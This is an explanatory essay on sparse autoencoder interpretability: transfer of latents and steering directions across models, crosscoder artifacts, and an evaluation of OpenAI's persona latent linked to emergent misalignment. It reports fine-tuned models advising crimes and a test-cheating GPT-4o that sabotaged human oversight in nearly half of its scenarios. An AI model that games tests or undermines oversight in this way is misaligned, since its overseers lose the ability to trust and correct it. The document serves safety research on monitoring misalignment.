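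Compared with the control, the original SAE became steadily worse at reconstructing Pythia's activations. In Gemma, the early layer stayed nearly stable and the late layer drifted most, as in Chopra's experiment. Adapting the SAE to each generation removed most of the reconstruction gap.

Adapting the SAE did not fully restore the individual latents. Gupte and colleagues trained classifiers on 35 tasks, such as recognising a programming language, using either all the latents or only the best one, two or five. On Pythia, the classifiers with all the latents did about as well as in the control series, but those limited to a few still did worse, even after the SAE had adapted. The information was still there but less concentrated in single latents. On Gemma, adapting the SAE largely repaired this too.

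They use a simplified, linear autoencoder to explain how reconstruction can recover when latents do not. Suppose z₁ is 1 when the code has a bug and −1 when it doesn't, and z₂ is an unrelated signal that is also 1 or −1. An equally good autoencoder could use the rotated pair

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The reconstruction is identical, and a classifier with both numbers can still recover the bug signal as (z₁′ − z₂′)/√2. But z₁′ is zero whenever z₁ and z₂ differ. If the signals are independent, this happens half the time, and z₁′ then gives no information about the bug. The best detector that uses only z₁′ would be right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for one that uses z₁. A real SAE's sparsity penalty favours some rotations over others, so the example shows only that this kind of loss is possible.

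The company can draw only limited conclusions from this experiment, for two reasons. The gap that Gupte and colleagues report between the two series excludes any harm that ordinary training on real text does to the SAE, and that is the harm the company would face. They also chose the best latents again for each model. If latent 41,207 stopped tracking bugs and latent 9,000 started tracking them instead, the classifiers would do just as well, but the company's alarm would stop working.

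### Stitching two different models together

An SAE from one model generally can't read another model's activations directly, because the numbers have different meanings and there may be more of them. Model stitching learns a translation. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained two linear maps between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, one in each direction:

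small ≈ M · large + m

large ≈ U · small + u

To use a small model's SAE on the large one, one can translate the activations down, run the SAE, and translate the result up. This is the same as building a new SAE in which each latent has

wᵢ′ = Mᵀwᵢ, aᵢ′ = aᵢ + wᵢ · m, dᵢ′ = Udᵢ

The encoder and the decoder therefore need different maps. If the large model represented everything at twice the size, the encoder weights would halve and the decoder directions would double. A user who translated a steering direction with the encoder's map would steer at only a quarter of the intended strength.

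Chen and colleagues found that reconstruction suffered badly:

| SAE moved | Variance unexplained, before and after | Increase in prediction loss, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 17%, 52% | 0.36, 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 11%, 39% | 0.08, 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 21%, 42% | 0.50, 0.85 |

Part of the reason is that the translated SAE can read and write only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. It works better as a starting point for training. On the Pythia pair, an SAE trained from it explained about 90 per cent of the variance and took 30 to 50 per cent less computation than training from scratch.

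For detection, they took classifiers built on a few of the small model's latents and applied them unchanged to the large model. On Pythia, this worked fairly well for most datasets but poorly for code and for identifying languages. After retraining on the same latents, the classifiers performed almost as well as the large model's own SAE. As with the bug alarm whose threshold was too high, the latents still carried the information, and only the rule for reading them was wrong.

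They also compared how strongly each latent supported the next token in the two models, based on its activity and output weights. Latents for sentence structure carried over fairly consistently. Latents for meaning tended to carry over either well or badly, so an average across the dictionary would not reliably show how well any one of them carried over.

### What happens to steering directions

Chen and colleagues tested steering with difference-in-means directions instead of latents. Each direction was meant to make a Gemma 2 model answer English prompts in another language. The table gives the percentage of 163 answers in the intended language for five of the 20 languages:

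| Language | 2B, own direction | 2B, direction from 9B | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

German carried over almost perfectly, but Greek barely carried over in one direction. Languages common in web text tended to carry over better. Oddly, for French, the borrowed direction worked far better than the large model's own. A borrowed direction can look excellent merely because the model's own is bad, so the company should report both success rates instead of only their ratio.

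Results were weaker for chat models following formatting instructions. Chen and colleagues suspect this was because they trained the maps on web text, without the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. They also examined one GPT-2 latent that reduced a later component's attention to other tokens. In the larger model, it still had this effect but could also have the opposite one.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, went further and moved directions between three models from different families, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment, which gave 12 combinations of concept and model pair. They measured how much of the receiving model's own performance a borrowed direction could match. For detection, they counted only the part of the AUC above chance. If the model's own probe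 scored 0.97 and a borrowed one 0.90, the share kept would be

(0.90 − 0.50) / (0.97 − 0.50) = 0.85

Borrowed probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of performance. Borrowed steering directions kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect, with strengths chosen to disturb neutral text equally, and kept a smaller share than probes in 11 of the 12 combinations. This comparison somewhat favours probes, because an AUC near its maximum of 1 can stay high even when separation gets worse. On a scale without that ceiling, probes kept 65 to 79 per cent, which was still more than steering in nine of the 12 combinations.

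Nine of the 12 results were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. Their maps also fitted text about the concepts less well than neutral text, so the maps may have caused some of the loss in steering effect. Still, the findings are a good reason not to assume that steering has transferred just because detection has.

A steering method that works in many models can still need different settings in each. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that steering between English and Chinese worked across four model families, over roughly a tenfold range of sizes, but the best layers differed substantially between models. If the company moves to a larger model, it could try layer 20 first, but it would have to search again for the best layer and strength.

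### Dictionaries trained on several models

A crosscoder avoids translation by learning one dictionary for two models. Each latent has a single activation value, which the encoder computes from both models' activations, and a separate decoder direction for each model. Researchers compare the lengths of the two directions, and if the base model's direction has zero length, they may conclude that fine-tuning introduced the concept.

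Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the sparsity penalty can produce this pattern by itself. For a latent with activity f, the penalty is

λ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

Suppose a concept contributes 0.5 to the base model's activations and 2 to the chat model's, and λ = 1. The same shrinkage that affects ordinary SAEs then reduces each contribution by λ/2, to 0 and 1.5. The concept is in both models but appears to exist only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

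They call the second problem latent decoupling. The crosscoder might learn a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire on the same text, instead of one shared latent. If all directions have length 1, the penalty is λf(1 + 1) for the shared latent and λf + λf for the two separate latents. These are equal, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared latent, even though it is the correct description.

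To detect these errors, they calculated, for each supposedly chat-only latent, the multiple of its contribution that best fitted the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. They did the same for the chat model, then divided the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A ratio near zero supports the claim that the concept is missing from the base model, and a high ratio counts against it. They used a similar ratio for the reconstructed part to detect decoupling.

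On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents, and most of them failed these checks. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents to a fixed value and has no penalty on length. One shared latent uses less of that limit than two separate ones. Most of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the checks.

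They also tested effects by adding groups of latents to the base model's activations and passing the result through the rest of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens of the reply that they scored, adding all the latents closed 78 per cent of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions. They then split the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-specific latents in half. Adding the more chat-specific half closed 50 per cent of the gap, while adding the other half closed only 6 per cent. In the standard crosscoder, ranking latents by the lengths of their directions did not identify the important ones.

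These are good results for finding what fine-tuning changed, but a crosscoder is less suited to checking invariance. Each latent has a single activation shared by both models, so the crosscoder cannot show that a latent fires on different text in each. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different places. About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the tokens that mark turns in a conversation, which base models rarely encounter.

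A universal SAE covers several models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each and one shared list of latents. Researchers can compare what the same latent does in each model, but they cannot assume that one label fits it in every model just because its number is the same.

### Which results researchers measured

| Work | Reconstruction | Firing | Label | Effect of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
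| Base and chat SAEs swapped in 2024 | Yes | Only the number of active latents | No | No |
| Chopra | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gupte and colleagues | Yes | Only the number of active latents | Indirectly, with the best latents chosen afresh | On classifiers, not on the model's text |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Combined with output weights | Indirectly, through classifiers | Mainly for difference-in-means directions |
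| Sadeghi and Becker | No SAE | No SAE | For probes | For difference-in-means directions |
| Minder and colleagues | Yes | One value for both models | For the pair of models together | For groups of latents, in the chat model |

None of these studies edited the same SAE latent before and after a model update and compared the model's outputs. The company needs this comparison and can run it on its own models.

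### Revalidating after an update

The company should release the updated model with the edit switched off, and keep the old model available for comparison. It can then proceed as follows:

1. Assemble one test set and run both models on it. It should include bugs found through failed tests, grouped by kind, along with correct code that resembles buggy code and a sample of recent requests.
2. Apply the old SAE to the new model. Record the variance explained and the increase in prediction loss, with and without the tokens that have extreme activations. A collapse like Gemma's means that the SAE needs further training or replacement.
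3. Compare how the latent fires in the two models on the same tokens.
4. If its activity has shifted, choose a new threshold on half of the test set and measure recall and false alarms on the other half.
5. Check the label again on the correct code, especially code with unusual but valid names.
6. Repeat the trial with and without the edit on new requests, including the random edits, the improved instruction and the limits on side effects.

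For step 3, *From Weights to Features* (2026) defines a convenient measure, the mean drift of a latent under a fixed SAE:

driftᵢ = average of |zᵢ(new model) − zᵢ(old model)|

If the latent's activity on three tokens changes from 6, 0 and 4 to 3, 3 and 4, its average stays the same, but its drift is 2. As with recall, the company should calculate drift separately for each kind of bug.

Using the same bugs for both models also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old model's latent caught 240 of 400 bugs and the new model's catches 200, missing 60 that the old one caught and catching 20 that it missed. Recall has fallen by 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 14. With a different set of 400 bugs for each model, the interval would be about 3 to 17.

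Different uses need different steps. Control depends mainly on step 6, and the earlier steps help explain failures. A bug alarm needs steps 3 to 5. A message telling customers that the assistant has noticed a bug depends most on step 5, and also on evidence that the new model still uses the information.

If the old SAE fails at step 2, training it further probably takes less compute than starting again. The company should then treat it as a new dictionary and search for the right latents again, even though latent 41,207 will keep its number and perhaps its old label in the company's records. The larger model in June will need its own SAE or a translated one, and the old number will be meaningless in that SAE unless the company translated the old one latent by latent.

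## Weighing the evidence in a real case: a feature linked to misalignment

The company and its latent 41,207 are imaginary, but OpenAI published similar evidence about a real latent in June 2025, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment occurs when developers train a model to behave badly on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and it starts to behave badly on unrelated tasks. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), GPT-4o learned to give wrong advice about car maintenance and then suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

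The researchers found a latent that seemed useful for explaining this change, detecting it and partly reversing it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these uses than for others.

### How OpenAI found and labelled the latent

The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions on each of eight subjects, including health and law, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and other copies on secure or insecure code. Then they asked every copy 44 other questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers in which a grading model found malicious intent or support for illegal or unethical acts.

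To find the latents involved, they compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran the 44 questions through both versions and recorded the average activity of each latent in an SAE with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on GPT-4o's base model.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their activity rose, averaged over nine misaligned copies (the insecure-code model and the eight with obviously wrong answers).
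3. They steered with the top 1,000, looking for latents that caused misalignment in the original model and reduced it in the fine-tuned ones.
4. They read the web documents and chats on which the most effective latents fired most strongly.

The latent with the largest steering effect was tenth in the activity ranking. None of the nine above it was among the ten latents with the largest effects, but those ranked 340th and 573rd were. Activity was therefore useful for narrowing 2.1 million latents to 1,000, but steering was needed to identify the important ones.

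In web text, latent 10 fired most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it fired on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. The researchers labelled it "toxic persona", but OpenAI's summary calls it "misaligned persona". The second name is too broad if misalignment includes giving wrong answers, because steering with the latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. Several other strong latents responded to sarcasm, and one of those increased factual errors.

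### What the latent predicted

The rise in latent 10's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, even when the researchers measured it on a single question. But they had also used nine of the misaligned models to produce the ranking, which made this test easier. The eight models with subtly wrong answers are a fairer test, although they share subjects and questions with the others.

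The sample was also small. Counting one model per dataset, the latent flagged all 17 misaligned models and none of the 9 aligned ones. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the miss rate could still be as high as 16 per cent and the false alarm rate as high as 28 per cent. Both limits also depend on treating the 26 models as a random sample of the models developers will train in future, which they are not.

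The researchers also trained separate models on different mixtures of correct and wrong examples. The latent became more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were wrong, but the misalignment score stayed at zero until the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. They describe this as an early signal, but the models trained with 5 per cent wrong examples never became misaligned by this measure. The latent's increased activity correctly indicated that the dataset contained wrong examples, but it was arguably a false positive if taken to mean that the model was misaligned.

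A copy of GPT-4o that learned to cheat on programming tests is better evidence that latent 10 can warn of misalignment. The model scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions, but latent 10 was more active in it than in a comparable model that had not learned to cheat. Other tests then showed that it behaved worse, sabotaging human oversight in 45.7 per cent of scenarios, compared with 22.9 per cent for the other model.

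The latent also seems to have missed some cases of misalignment. A version of GPT-4o without safety training had a misalignment score of 7 per cent, partly because it suggested suicide to vulnerable users. Fine-tuning on code written by people raised the score to between 17 and 25 per cent, yet latent 10 was not very active in models trained on human-written data. The researchers regard this as a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment, and they may be right, but an operator deciding whether a model is safe to release would still want to know about it.

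### What steering changed

Steering the original GPT-4o towards latent 10 raised its misalignment score from 0 to 57 per cent. Since the latent was the best of 1,000 on these questions, a new set of questions might give a somewhat lower score, but luck could hardly explain such a large effect. Steering away from the latent almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but worked less well on the model trained on bad legal advice. In both directions, the researchers looked for the strongest effect that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

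Another experiment suggests why fine-tuning would activate this latent. When the researchers steered the original model towards it, the model became better at predicting every set of wrong answers and worse at predicting almost every set of correct ones. Training on wrong answers therefore favors activating the latent. This is good evidence for OpenAI's explanation that the model learned various personas from its pre-training text and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the unpleasant ones.

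### Replications and rival explanations

Outsiders can't check latent 10 because GPT-4o's weights are not public, but they have looked for similar latents in open models. Arditi and Chen (2025), who started their work before they learned of OpenAI's, describe one such search in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they found latents for villains, manipulation and sarcasm that became stronger after training on bad medical advice. Setting ten such latents to zero in one layer of each model significantly reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. In Llama, the same latents also became stronger after training on good medical advice, though not by as much. A detector would therefore need to compare each model with one that had similar but harmless training.

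Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues made that comparison in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), using dictionaries that other groups had released. From the features whose activity had changed most, they chose about 30 per model, largely by their labels, and steered with each. One in five caused emergent misalignment. As in GPT-4o, the size of the change in activity did not predict which features would do so. Steering with the strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, while fine-tuning reached at most 35 per cent in any model.

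They also steered three of the models with 50 random latents each, drawn from those whose activity had changed most:

| Model | Average best misalignment rate, chosen latents | Average best misalignment rate, random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The chosen latents had a slight advantage, because Vetter and colleagues tried extra steering strengths for promising ones. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the labels seem to have helped the search. But the low averages mean that most latents with a suitable label had little effect.

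Latents that caused misalignment could not always be used to suppress it. The latents that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to suppress it across all three subjects, while another Gemma 2 latent cut the rate to about 1 per cent. A developer who wants to suppress misalignment therefore needs to test suppression directly.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, covers the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. The one that fell furthest, labelled "assistant persona", fires most strongly on the marker that opens the model's reply. Amplifying it reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1 per cent in every misaligned model. Many of the latents that restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when the researchers turned them down in the original model. The follow-up therefore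 distinguishes latents that cause misalignment from latents that protect against it.

Some researchers question whether such latents cause the change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) distinguishes a cause that exists before fine-tuning from a description of a model that is already misaligned, and calls for comparisons with random directions. OpenAI's latent partly meets the standard for a pre-existing cause. The SAE came from the base model, so the direction existed before fine-tuning, but the researchers needed misaligned models to pick it out. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep personas apart. It proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires in other personas. If the assistant still turned harmful, a general collapse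 would not be necessary for misalignment.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most activated their misalignment latents, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers with the same content did. So the villainous content alone isn't enough to explain the misalignment, and something about the format or the model-written style also matters.

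### Three uses and their weakest claims

The table applies the six claims to three possible uses of latent 10. The ratings are an outside judgement of OpenAI's published results, since OpenAI did not rate its evidence this way.

| Claim | Explaining why GPT-4o changed | Warning that a model has become misaligned | Suppressing misalignment in a deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent is live | Shown | Shown | Shown |
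| It covers the concept | Partly shown: other latents also matter | Partly shown: not very active after training on human-written data | Partly shown: less effective on bad legal advice |
| The label is right | Partly shown: it fits the strongest passages and the steered answers | Partly shown, for the same reason | Not needed: the researchers chose the latent by its effect |
| The edit causes the change | Partly shown: steering works, but may exceed what fine-tuning did | Not needed | Shown |
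| It beats the alternatives without undue harm | Not needed | Not tested | Not tested for harm to ordinary abilities, and retraining is a strong rival |
| It holds in the target model | Shown for the fine-tuned copies | Partly shown: only after brief fine-tuning | Not tested in a deployed model |

**Explanation.** OpenAI's researchers reasonably call their account a plausible explanation and say they have only a limited understanding of how the latents relate to behaviour. The weakest claim is coverage, because no single latent reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour, and the assistant latent also plays a part. The evidence better supports the claim that strengthening this latent contributes to emergent misalignment than the claim that this latent is the reason for it.

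One more experiment could measure the contribution. Steering away from the latent may remove far more than fine-tuning added. A closer test would return its activity in the fine-tuned model to what it was in the original model on the same text. If M₀ is the original misalignment score, M₁ the score after fine-tuning and M₂ the score with the latent restored, then

share explained = (M₁ − M₂) / (M₁ − M₀)

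With made-up scores of 0, 60 and 24 per cent, the share is (60 − 24)/60, or 0.6. The other 40 per cent of the increase would need another explanation. If the latents interact, their separate shares may not add up to 1, so the researchers would also have to restore several at once.

OpenAI proposes using such features in an early warning system, but acknowledges that its own case was favourable because the researchers already knew about the bad behaviour, could reproduce it easily and compared models before and after a short period of training. When they ranked the latents using only prompts from the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. This is encouraging, but someone would have had to recognise those latents as important.

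Of the claims needed to use the latent as a warning, the least supported is that it works better than the alternatives. The researchers say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods, which is useful to know but doesn't measure how well the latent detects misalignment. A fair comparison would give a linear probe and a difference-in-means direction the same models to learn from, then test both against the latent on new kinds of misalignment. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compares several methods, including an SAE, but that SAE has only 256 latents, so it is a poor stand-in for one with 2.1 million.

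**Suppression.** OpenAI writes in its summary that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument" and that answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly at strengths that caused misalignment. The weakest claim is again about alternatives, and here steering looks worse than retraining. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score from 17.7 to 0.1 per cent. Training it on correct health advice worked nearly as well, so a developer who can retrain the model has little reason to steer every answer.

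If a developer did need to steer, the assistant latent looks like a better choice than the toxic one. But a coherence score would not show whether a coherent answer is wrong, and strong steering has damaged models' knowledge before, so the developer would have to test ordinary abilities first. Moving to another model would also require new tests. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, moved a persona direction into a Qwen 2.5 model that shared only its pre-training with the source. The effect carried over but was small, with the direction producing misaligned answers 2.83 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions.

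### How the stakes change the verdict

Whether this evidence is good enough depends on what someone does with it and what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a model is misaligned, given that the latent has raised an alarm. Let H be the benefit of acting if the model is misaligned, and C the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile on average when pH exceeds (1 − p)C, which means

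p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a developer fine-tunes 1,000 models a year and 10 become misaligned. The alarm flags 9 of these and about 50 (5 per cent) of the others. So p, the share of flagged models that are misaligned, is 9/59, or about 15 per cent.

Suppose that catching a misaligned model gains 100 units and having a person review a healthy one loses 1. Review is worthwhile whenever p exceeds 1 per cent, which it easily does here, so the developer should review all 59. If the system instead deleted every flagged model automatically, and each wrongful deletion lost 50 units, p would have to exceed 33 per cent, and this alarm does not meet that threshold.

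High stakes can therefore justify using the latent before the evidence for it is strong. If missing a misaligned model would be disastrous and a review takes little work, even a mediocre alarm is worth having. The developer needs much stronger evidence to release a model because the latent is inactive, since whole classes of misalignment might not activate it.

On these grounds, OpenAI's evidence was ample for a research hypothesis. If the hypothesis had been wrong, other groups would have wasted effort on some experiments, and the ones they ran have taught them a good deal. The evidence also justifies trying the latent as an extra flag for human reviewers, alongside ordinary tests of behaviour.

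The evidence does not justify automatic suppression, which changes every answer, not just the bad ones. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 would be misaligned, and steering fixes all of those but spoils 1 in 100 of the rest. It would spoil about ten good answers for each bad one it fixed. That might be acceptable if the bad answers were dangerous enough, but the developer would need to know the real rates before deciding. If a model is known to be misaligned and its operator can't take it offline, steering might be reasonable until retraining is finished.

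### Who has to check a released dictionary

In the replications of OpenAI's work, Arditi and Chen trained and released dictionaries that Vetter and colleagues reused. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, hosts the dictionaries with a steering tool. The testing *Standards* divide responsibility for validation between a test's developer and anyone who puts it to a new use, and the same division would work for dictionaries.

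The maker knows things that a user can't easily discover. For example, Arditi and Chen report that about 0.5 per cent of their training data was related to misalignment, which matters to anyone arguing that latents linked to misalignment arise on their own. A maker should also publish the model and layer, the reconstruction quality, the share of dead latents and how the labels were written. It can't be expected to measure recall for every concept a user may want to detect.

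An SAE's details can be misreported by the time they reach a user. Arditi and Chen describe their SAEs as BatchTopK, but the Neuronpedia page for one of the Qwen SAEs, from Arditi's *Finding Misaligned Persona Features in Open-Weight Models*, lists the architecture as "standard". If a user's software followed that entry and ran the SAE without BatchTopK's limit on active latents, extra latents could fire, and any threshold from the original work would be unreliable. The host should correct such entries, but because the user would be the one acting on the wrong numbers, the user should reproduce a few of the maker's published results before relying on the SAE.

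Vetter and colleagues did much of what a user should do. They took many labels from Neuronpedia but used them only to choose candidates, then steered with each candidate and compared the results with random latents. Their tests justify their own conclusions about the four models, but a company that wants to put one of those latents in a safety monitor would still need to measure misses and false alarms on its own models.

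The burden of validation moves back to the maker if it promotes a particular use. A group that releases a dictionary for research should describe it accurately. If the group advertises the same dictionary as a misalignment detector, it should also report detection rates, compare the dictionary with simpler detectors and list the kinds of misalignment it has tested. For GPT-4o, OpenAI would have to supply nearly all of this evidence, since nobody outside the company can run the tests.
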